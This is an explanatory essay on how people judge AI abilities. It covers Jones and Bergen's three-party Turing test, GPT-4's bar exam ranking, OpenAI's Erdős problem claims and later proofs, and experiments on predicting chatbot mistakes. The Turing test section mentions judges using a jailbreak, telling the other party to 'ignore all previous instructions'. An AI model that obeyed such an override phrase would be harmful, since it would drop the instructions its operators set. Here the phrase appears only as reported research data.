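Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much larger and stricter test at the University of California San Diego. They released their results as a preprint in 2025 and published them in PNAS in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited two groups, 126 undergraduates at the university and 158 paid participants from Prolific.

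Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. The judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the human, with no option to answer "unsure". The person and the AI both tried to be picked as the human, whereas the organisers in 2014 had asked the hidden humans just to be themselves. The software delayed the AI's messages according to their length, so that speed would not give it away. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, which typically had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

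Some of the language models received a persona prompt, with instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Others received a prompt without a persona, which stated that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. Both prompts included recent news and details that the human players would know, such as current psychology courses. A version of ELIZA served as a check that the judges were paying attention. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the AI as the human.

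| AI system | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The judges probably weren't just guessing, although that would also produce a score near 50%. If they had been, they would have picked ELIZA about half the time, but they picked it only 23% of the time. Guessing is even less likely to explain GPT-4.5's result, because judges in both groups chose it over the real person significantly more often than chance. The interval calculation used for Eugene gives a range of about 67% to 78% for GPT-4.5.

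The evidence for LLaMa-3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, is less clear. Jones and Bergen counted it as passing among the undergraduates because its score was not significantly below 50%, but that does not prove that the students could not tell it from a person. They picked it as the human in 49 of 108 games, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 55%, so they may have been able to spot it nearly two times in three.

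Eugene's 33% is not directly comparable with these scores, because its judges did not have to choose which party was human, but their marks allow a rough conversion. Counting "unsure" as halfway between "human" and "machine", three of the 30 judges rated Eugene as more human than the real person, seven gave both the same mark, and 20 favoured the person. Splitting the ties evenly gives Eugene 6.5 wins out of 30, or about 22%, which is close to ELIZA's score with Jones and Bergen's judges. The judges and rules differed too much for a precise comparison, but the conversion suggests that Eugene was far below GPT-4.5's level.

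### What the judges asked and what they relied on

Turing had imagined interrogators asking for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move, but Jones and Bergen found questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. In 61% the judge made small talk about the other party's day or personal details, and in 50% the judge asked about things like opinions, feelings and humour. When explaining their verdicts, judges most often mentioned the style of the writing or how the conversation flowed, though some cited only a feeling.

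Small talk was popular but often not very informative. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because models have learned from so much human writing about them. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions. Few did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, so the results don't show that the tricks themselves work.

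Judges also tended to be right when they picked a participant as the human for not knowing something. Turing seems to have foreseen that weakness could look human. In one of his sample exchanges, the answer to an addition problem comes after a pause of about 30 seconds and is off by 100. To pass for human, a language model has to hide how much it knows about nearly everything, not just the skill at arithmetic that a machine would have had to hide in 1950.

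Some of the votes for ELIZA show how much a judge's verdict depends on what they expect of AI. Several people judged it human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be a machine. They were presumably used to polite, helpful chatbots, and ELIZA, a program from 1966, was neither. They held a mistaken belief about AI's manners, which is hard to describe as an inflated view of what AI can do.

Jones and Bergen take results like these to mean that the test now measures "humanlikeness" more than intelligence. More exactly, it measures how well a machine fits a judge's idea of people, or departs from the judge's idea of AI. This explains how judges could pick GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked real people. Scores could also change as people's expectations change, even if the models stay the same.

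### Whether GPT-4.5 really passed

GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test on the usual reading of Turing's game. The judges compared it directly with a person, had to choose which was human, and were wrong more often than not. The objections are mainly about how demanding this version of the game was.

Five minutes gave each judge little time for two conversations, so Jones and Bergen ran another preregistered study of 396 games, with 205 people from Prolific and a fixed 15 minutes per game. They used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models again did at least as well as the people they were compared with, although GPT-5's lead over 50% was only marginally significant.

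The model changed between the two studies, so the extra time may not explain the drop from 73% to 59%. LLaMa-3.1 is a better comparison because it played under the same prompt in both. Its score with judges from Prolific fell from 65% to 56%, a difference small enough to be chance. In the five-minute games, judges had also been better at spotting LLaMa-3.1 when a game ran longer. More time may therefore help judges somewhat, and 15 minutes is still much shorter than the contact a fraudster might have with a victim. Jones and Bergen suggest tests lasting an hour or more.

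The judges were students and online volunteers with no special training, which is what Turing asked for when he wrote of an "average interrogator". Those who said they knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at the task. But the judges got no feedback after each round, and the study doesn't show how AI researchers would do, or people who had practised or stood to win money. Its judges were suited to testing whether ordinary people can be fooled in a chat, but it leaves open whether anyone at all can tell the difference.

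The most serious objection concerns the persona prompt, since GPT-4.5's score fell from 73% to 36% without it. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. This is a good argument that the combination of model and prompt passed, but the gap still matters because a person told to convince a stranger that they are human would not normally need advice on how to come across. Bergen drew the same distinction in UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out how.

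Some also suspect that GPT-4.5 passed mainly because it used slang and a casual tone. Jones and Bergen argue that such tricks cannot be enough, because the AI had to seem more human than an actual person. But if judges decide largely on style, a machine with the right style can beat a person who writes more formally. Jones and Bergen partly concede this when they suggest that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

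Eugene and GPT-4.5 both played young characters. Eugene's age and nationality excused answers that made little sense, whereas GPT-4.5's character gave it a conversational style, and the model still had to converse well enough for judges to pick it over a real person as the human. Even so, GPT-4.5's success shows that a prompted model can pass for human in a brief chat, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model could do, for example, an accountant's work.

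### What the news reports told readers

The University of Reading's announcement got the pass mark wrong and misdescribed the votes. UC San Diego's was far more accurate, listing the need for a persona prompt among its main points and reporting the lower scores obtained without one. Headlines had less room for such conditions, and neither PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* nor the title of Jones and Bergen's paper mentions a prompt.

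The San Diego announcement could still mislead readers because it compares GPT-4.5's 73% with 21% for the older GPT-4o, which it calls a baseline system, without mentioning that GPT-4o never received the persona prompt. In an earlier test by Jones, Bergen and colleagues, where each judge talked to only one party, judges took GPT-4o with a persona prompt for a human 77% of the time. The prompt may therefore account for most of the apparent gap between the two models.

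The announcement also reports Bergen's explanation that the models won because they made mistakes like a human, but the experiments did not test this. Judges who treated ignorance as a sign that they were talking to a human were usually right, which suggests that the models were not especially good at imitating ignorance.

There is little evidence in either case of how readers interpreted the news. Warwick and Shah report that Wikipedia's page on the Turing test had 71,578 views on 9 June 2014, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 on a typical day in 2015. The announcement made people curious, but page views cannot show whether they concluded that machines could now converse like humans or that the claim was hype. Jones and Bergen asked their participants how intelligent they thought AI was, but did not study people who had only read about the result.

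## The bar exam and the Erdős problems: two claims of expert-level performance

Passing for human in a short chat is weak evidence that a model could do skilled work. Professional exams and unsolved mathematical problems look like better evidence, because normally only people with years of training do well on either. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test people generally have to pass to become lawyers in the United States. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved mathematical problems.

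GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but its ranking came from a comparison with an unusually weak group of candidates. GPT-5 had only found solutions to the Erdős problems that other people had already published. But by the following May, another OpenAI model had disproved a famous conjecture, so people who took the October correction as proof that AI was far from solving such problems were wrong too.

### How GPT-4 reached the 90th percentile

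OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, around the 90th percentile of test-takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th percentile. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and other written tasks. The legal press repeated the ranking, for instance in the ABA Journal article *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

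The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) identified a likely source, a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois that puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July. On the latest available chart for a July exam in Illinois, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

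About 23% of July candidates nationally are retaking the exam, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-timers alone. He assumed that their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 287.6, and estimated the standard deviation from New York's pass rate. His figures imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is (298 − 287.6)/35, or about 0.3, standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than the scores of roughly 62% of first-timers.

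GPT-4 ranks lower still among people who passed. Of every 100 first-timers, about 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 69 pass. GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, which includes the 31 who fail, so it outscores 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives 48%, which is his table's figure for a score of 300.) The table shows GPT-4's estimated percentile against each group.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
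|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The right comparison group depends on the question. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez recommends first-time test-takers for a general ranking, and people who passed for a comparison with actual lawyers. The February group is probably not the best choice for any question about lawyers' abilities. Rankings among people who passed have a weakness too, because candidates have little reason to aim for more than a pass.

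The essay scores are less certain than they appear in the table. Official graders train for the job, follow a detailed scoring guide and first mark 30 practice essays to check that they agree. The researchers who marked GPT-4's essays were trained lawyers, but they reported no scoring guide. They compared its answers with sample "good" answers from Maryland, whose scores are unpublished. When they first marked the essays, they also knew that a machine had written them, although independent lawyers who later marked blinded samples gave scores at least as high. Martínez calculates that if the essay score was nine points too high, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd percentile among first-time test-takers to the 24th.

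Even so, GPT-4 almost certainly passed. Its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark, and when Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half, the model got 75.6% right, compared with 75.7% in the original test. GPT-3.5 would have ranked around the 2nd percentile among first-time test-takers, so GPT-4 was still a huge improvement. OpenAI overstated GPT-4's rank, but it would be a bigger mistake to conclude that the model had failed or barely improved.

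### Why an exam score says less about a model

An exam covers a small part of a job. It is useful for licensing people because those who have the skills it tests usually have others that it doesn't test. Someone who can analyse an unfamiliar contract dispute under time pressure can probably also read a long case file and notice that a document is missing. We know from experience that these skills usually go together in people, but we can't assume they do in a language model without checking.

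GPT-4's other exam results show how weak the link can be. According to Martínez, it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentile on Advanced Placement English Literature, an exam for high school students. A person who wrote excellent legal essays would be very unlikely to do so badly. Martínez sees the mismatch as a reason to suspect that the bar essays were graded too generously, which may also be true.

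Differences in memory make it even harder to compare GPT-4's score with a human's. Human candidates take the bar exam without books, so knowing the rules is evidence of months of study. GPT-4 had learned from so much text that, as Martínez puts it, it could in effect take the exam "open-book". OpenAI checked whether exam questions had appeared in the training data, and where they had, it also scored the model without them and reported the lower result. This accounts for repeated questions, but not for the advantage of having trained on a large amount of similar material.

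*Caveat Lector* (2024), a critique of language models in legal practice, concludes that one passing score on the bar exam gives limited insight into how GPT-4 would handle real legal problems. It still calls the performance "unquestionably impressive", because parts of the exam require candidates to draft memos about complicated situations. The exam is also an imperfect test of human lawyers, whose daily work isn't answering multiple-choice questions about general principles of law. A law firm would learn more by testing the model on a sample of the firm's own work.

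### GPT-5 and ten "open" problems

Mathematical research seems to avoid this difficulty, since solving an open problem is the job itself, not a stand-in for it. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, some deep and some obscure. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to track them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" on the site between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of the solutions were already years old.

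In October 2025 OpenAI researchers described using GPT-5 on the site's open problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. After a modest first post, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

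Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a paper with a solution, and that GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, head of rival company Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised, as Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*.

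Much of the confusion came from the phrase "found solutions", which can mean locating existing solutions or working out new ones. The Decoder reports that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck also used the phrase, although he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. Sellke's "listed as open" was accurate, but few readers outside mathematics would have known how little that label meant.

GPT-5 was still good at the search. Mathematicians normally follow chains of references or try to guess the phrase an earlier author used. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes giving the model the problem statement instead. Problem 339, for example, came from a 100-page paper with many other problems and roughly 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer.

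Some critics overcorrected. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". According to Bloom, the model had found references, and OpenAI's staff had presented them as new solutions. Olson also took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was getting "fuzzier". But it was mainly evidence of how carelessly the company checked its announcements, and it revealed little about how fast its models were improving.

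### The unit distance problem and the 722 manuscripts

AI models solved genuinely open Erdős problems within three months. On 25 December 2025, Kevin Barreto announced a solution to Problem 333 that he and his collaborator Liam Price believed was the first by AI alone. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. By 4 January, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

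These were minor problems, but the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is one of the best known in geometry. It asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart in a straight line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

Erdős found that a grid can give more pairs if one counts a suitable distance longer than the grid's spacing. On a grid with spacing 1, a point far from the edge has 12 others exactly 5 away, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes all those distances 1. Larger grids allow distances that occur in more ways, and Erdős obtained about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs among *n* points, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that it must do so in every arrangement.

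An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. For infinitely many values of *n*, it constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid points correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more pairs at distance 1. Nobody knows the true maximum, since the best upper limit is still about *n*^(4/3).

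Outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). Bloom, one of those mathematicians, called the result "both surprising and impressive". He thought people had missed the construction because finding it required doubting Erdős's conjecture, spending a long time on an unpromising approach and knowing the relevant number theory. He also stressed that human researchers had significantly improved the original proof.

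In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each advance solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts bearing on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote that mathematicians' reactions ranged from excitement to frustration, but that AI had clearly become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

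### Whether the false claim cost OpenAI credibility

The October 2025 mistake affected coverage of the unit distance result. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* cited it as a reason to scrutinise the result, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* noted that OpenAI had released outside validation after "earlier missteps". Neither article measures whether the mistake made readers less likely to believe the later claim.

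It does not seem to have made the mathematician Timothy Gowers hard to convince. When Bubeck told him about the unit distance result on a video call, Gowers mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, which would have impressed him more than the actual result. He believed it and spent the evening "adjusting my world view". But Gowers knew the field and was soon able to read the paper, so his reaction is a poor guide to the public's.

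The mistake may have made people more sceptical of anything OpenAI announced, or the outside checks may have made the true claim more convincing. An experiment could separate these effects by showing some people the 2025 correction before they read about the 2026 result, with and without the mathematicians' endorsement.

### Two meanings of the "AI effect"

People can also accept that a machine has done something but decide that it was less impressive than they had thought. The "AI effect" in its older sense is the habit of redefining intelligence after each success so that whatever machines can do no longer counts. Bloom saw a similar reaction in early 2026, when AI solutions to easier Erdős problems led some people to assume that all the problems were trivial. On 16 April he responded by listing his ten favourites, including the unit distance problem. OpenAI announced its disproof about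 a month later.

Such discounting is sometimes reasonable. Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He did not claim that the model had worked this way. Mathematicians would also have learned more from a proof than from a counterexample if a human had produced it, so he was not applying a special standard to AI. GPT-4's poor English results also give an independent reason to read less into its bar score. Discounting becomes a problem when someone's only reason for calling a task easy is that a machine has done it.

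Lay people who discount every success in this way will tend to underestimate what AI can do next. They could counter this by naming in advance a task that would change their minds, as Bloom more or less did with his list.

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin gave the term another meaning in 2023. They first asked people to rate the capacity of humans and AI for 20 traits. Respondents rated humans higher on all of them, but the gap was small for some, which the researchers called "shared", and large for "distinctive" ones such as personality and morality. About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each trait was to being human. According to Stanford's business school, those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential.

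This experiment measured people's idea of human nature, not their beliefs about what AI can do. A reader could accept that AI reasons well and still decide that morality matters more to being human. Reactions may also have changed as chatbots became familiar. A Society for Personality and Social Psychology article on the study raises the question of whether regular users still feel threatened by AI's advances.

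In other experiments, reported in *AI-induced dehumanization*, participants who saw a humanlike mind in an AI agent with social and emotional skills judged people to be less human and treated them worse. The effect weakened when the agent had abilities that humans lack. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because the first concerns which traits define humanity and the second concerns how human particular people seem.

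### Checks that separate the true claims from the false ones

Repeating the work would not have exposed either false claim. GPT-4 got almost the same multiple-choice score when Martínez tested it again, and the solutions GPT-5 located could be correct without being new.

Judging the mathematical results requires knowing how many problems the model attempted, just as judging the bar exam result required knowing who the other test-takers were. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 with solutions or progress were roughly 9%. In May, Google DeepMind's best system had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or under 3%. These rates are remarkable for problems that experts had left unsolved, but someone who heard only about the successes might expect these systems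 to solve most of the problems they are given.

Checking a claim to have solved an open problem also requires searching the literature for earlier solutions. In January 2026 a DeepMind-led team that had worked through 700 of Bloom's "open" problems reported new solutions to four and old, forgotten solutions to nine. The search matters most for obscure problems. Noga Alon, a mathematician who commented on the unit distance result, believed everyone in the field had thought about that problem, so an earlier disproof could hardly have gone unnoticed.

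In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by proving that equations describing the flow of fluids can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the questions that followed about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. A literature search could not have found that research. The dispute was over credit and did not affect the validity of the model's proof.

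Independent verification catches errors such as the wrong sign in October. Experts can check a proof by reading it, or a computer can check one written in a formal language such as Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code. None of the three withdrawn papers did.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a given statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is the right one. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said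 that the code did, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the main result had been checked.

*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance disproof that covers the main theorem. The Lean version assumes two older published results without proving them, and the researchers checked by hand that they had stated both correctly.

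## Experiments on predicting when a chatbot will be wrong

On a smaller scale, chatbot users meet surprises like GPT-4's poor result in English literature. They see a few answers and have to guess which other questions the chatbot would get right. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people guess by human projection, assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI. The two researchers modeled this habit mathematically and tested the model in three experiments.

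### Why an easy mistake looks so damning

In the model, a person assumes that every agent, human or AI, has a single ability, θ, in a subject such as mathematics. Every task has a difficulty, δ. The person expects the agent to succeed with probability *p*(θ, δ), which rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of standardised tests use similar models to estimate students' ability.

The projection enters through the difficulty. A task's difficulty for AI, δ_A, may differ from its difficulty for people, δ_H, but the person perceives a mixture of the two:

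perceived AI difficulty = λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A

The degree of projection, λ, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the person judges correctly how hard the task is for AI, and at 1 they judge this entirely by how hard the task is for people.

Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak. The user expects a strong agent to solve 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, and a weak agent to solve 75% and 20%. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The chatbot then fails an easy task. A strong agent would do this 5% of the time and a weak one 25% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the chatbot is strong falls to

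(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 17%.

Failing a hard task damages an agent's reputation less than failing an easy one, because even a strong agent would fail hard tasks 30% of the time. Failing a hard task leaves a 27% probability that the agent is strong, while solving one raises that probability to 78%.

The table compares this user with one who thinks that how hard a task is for humans is irrelevant to AI. The second user expects a strong agent to solve 82.5% of tasks of either kind and a weak agent to solve 47.5%, the same averages as the first user expects.

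| What the chatbot does | Chance it is strong, if human difficulty matters | Chance it is strong, if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 17% | 25% |
| Fails a hard task | 27% | 25% |
| Solves an easy task | 56% | 63% |
| Solves a hard task | 78% | 63% |

The first user is reasoning correctly if the chatbot fails more often on tasks that people find harder. But suppose it solves 80% of tasks, whether people find them easy or hard. After seeing it fail an easy task, the first user expects it to solve only 28% of hard tasks (70% × 1/6 + 20% × 5/6), which is 52 percentage points too low. If the same user had instead seen it solve a hard task, they would expect it to solve 91% of easy tasks, which is 11 points too high.

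### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to mathematics problems

To test whether people think this way, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international test of school mathematics, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the share of adult volunteers who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave every problem to ChatGPT 3.5, which solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for people. It got roughly a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

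One group of 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's answers, and another group of 222 predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person. Neither group heard about the other, so the instructions did not lead participants to compare people with AI. Participants tried each problem themselves before predicting the answer.

For every 10-point rise in a problem's difficulty for humans, participants lowered their predicted success rate by about 6.5 points for people and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate barely changed with difficulty. Participants expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they overrated it on the easiest and underrated it on the hardest. These errors largely cancelled out, so their average prediction, 80%, was almost exactly right.

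The slope for ChatGPT may be gentler because people pictured it as a person who is very good at mathematics, for whom even the hard problems are not that hard. The 10% of participants who were most optimistic about human test-takers also had a gentle slope, of −0.35. The gentler slope for ChatGPT therefore does not necessarily mean that people project only about half as much as they could.

In a second stage, participants saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and revised their prediction for another, always a hard one. Their predictions rose about 13 points more, according to the estimated slopes, when ChatGPT had solved a hard problem than when it had solved an easy one. Difficulty mattered less after a failure, as predictions fell only about 5 points more when ChatGPT had failed an easy problem than when it had failed a hard one. This asymmetry is consistent with the model, because the strong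 and weak agents in the worked example produce similar gaps, of 11 and 5 points, when the user predicts a hard task.

### Choosing between people and AI

Projection can lead people to give AI the wrong jobs. Suppose an AI system is better than people at hard tasks and worse at easy ones. Someone who projects fully and sees it beat people at the hard tasks will conclude that it is more able overall, and so better at the easy tasks too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects fully ends up using AI for both kinds of task or for neither. Using it for neither can last indefinitely, because a person who never tries AI gets no evidence that it works.

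The researchers tested this by having participants complete 60 practice rounds. In each round, they gave a mathematics problem to either a random person or the AI and saw whether their choice solved it. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would average 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving every problem to the AI would average 13.2, a fairly small loss, and giving every problem to people would average 10.1.

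One group was shown a humanlike AI called "Morgan", and the other a "black box" with no human features. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group. Dreyfuss and Raux explain the difference by saying that a humanlike presentation encourages people to project. But most of the Morgan group made a choice that full projection rules out, so full projection cannot describe most people.

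These percentages come from only 117 participants, and the 95% confidence interval for the 19-point difference is about 4 to 35 points. An earlier sample of 309 people also gave the AI all the problems less often when it was a black box, but did not make the best choice more often. Many seem to have misjudged which problems people found hard, so the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

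The practice rounds also gave participants only weak evidence. Even a participant who split the 30 easy problems evenly would have seen only 15 results for people and 15 for the AI. With so few, chance typically shifts the difference between the two success rates by about 16 points, which is more than the true gap of 12. Some participants who gave the AI everything may have done so because they saw it do well on the easy problems. Projection may therefore not have caused every bad choice, though this doesn't explain why the Morgan group made more of them.

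### The strange mistakes of a parenting chatbot

The third experiment used a real product, a chatbot called Dewey on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stored answer that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a question the parent didn't ask. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or on brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but it is easier to imagine a person making the first mistake.

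Dreyfuss and Raux selected five pairs of real mistakes. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as a more reasonable misunderstanding. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two mistakes, either both reasonable or both unreasonable. The unreasonable mistakes reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did.

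At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used Dewey. Because so few people used it, the evidence for a difference in use is much weaker than the evidence for a difference in link choices.

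Both groups judged the same chatbot, and its answers are mostly useful, so the stranger mistakes gave people a worse impression than it deserved. Their reaction may still have been reasonable. They had seen five answers and knew little else about Dewey, and a system that confuses car seats with baby food could well be worse in general than one that doesn't. Researchers would have to compare many chatbots to find out whether strange mistakes are a poor guide to quality.

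### From one question to the next

The mathematics experiment covered one subject, but people use the same chatbot for recipes, tax questions and poems. Vafa and colleagues studied how far people generalize from one question to another. They write a capability belief as *b*(*x*|*f*). Their human generalization function, *b*(*x*|*x*′, *f*), is that belief after the person has seen how the model answered a different question, *x*′. People also generalize about each other. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*, an account of the research, gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar. You might expect that friend to be good at constructing sentences too.

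The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 sets on subjects from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's expectations about the other. Wrong answers seemed to change expectations more often than right ones. A small language model trained on the judgments estimated the average chance of a change at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalize only between subjects that seem to need the same ability, such as mathematics and physics.

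Generalizing in this way can make a more capable model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is more capable, but a user who has seen it do advanced calculus will probably trust it with all three subjects, including the one it can't do.

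If the user has ten questions in each subject, the first model gets ten questions and answers them all correctly. The second gets thirty and answers twenty correctly and ten wrongly. It gives ten more right answers than the first but also ten wrong ones, so it is the worse choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

To test whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight on how well people's expectations would match the models' answers. For users who rely on a model if they think it is at least 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For users who insist on 99%, the scoring counts an unexpected mistake 99 times as heavily as an unexpected success. With that weighting, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, came first with 0.392.

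This evidence is weaker than it looks because the gap is tiny and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, with the small language model's estimates used in place of people's judgments. The calculation also adjusts for how many mistakes each model makes. At the 99% level, the score is almost entirely the average doubt that people would have about the answers the model gets wrong, and making fewer mistakes does not help GPT-4's score.

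Suppose GPT-4 got 20 questions out of 100 wrong and Alpaca got 60 wrong. Alpaca would still be much riskier for a cautious user, even if its mistakes were slightly easier to predict. The arithmetic example shows that a better model can be worse in use, but these scores do not establish that GPT-4 was worse in use than Alpaca.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Users usually see an answer before they decide whether to trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people make that decision. Each of 301 participants read 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Most had little relevant knowledge of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they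 chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

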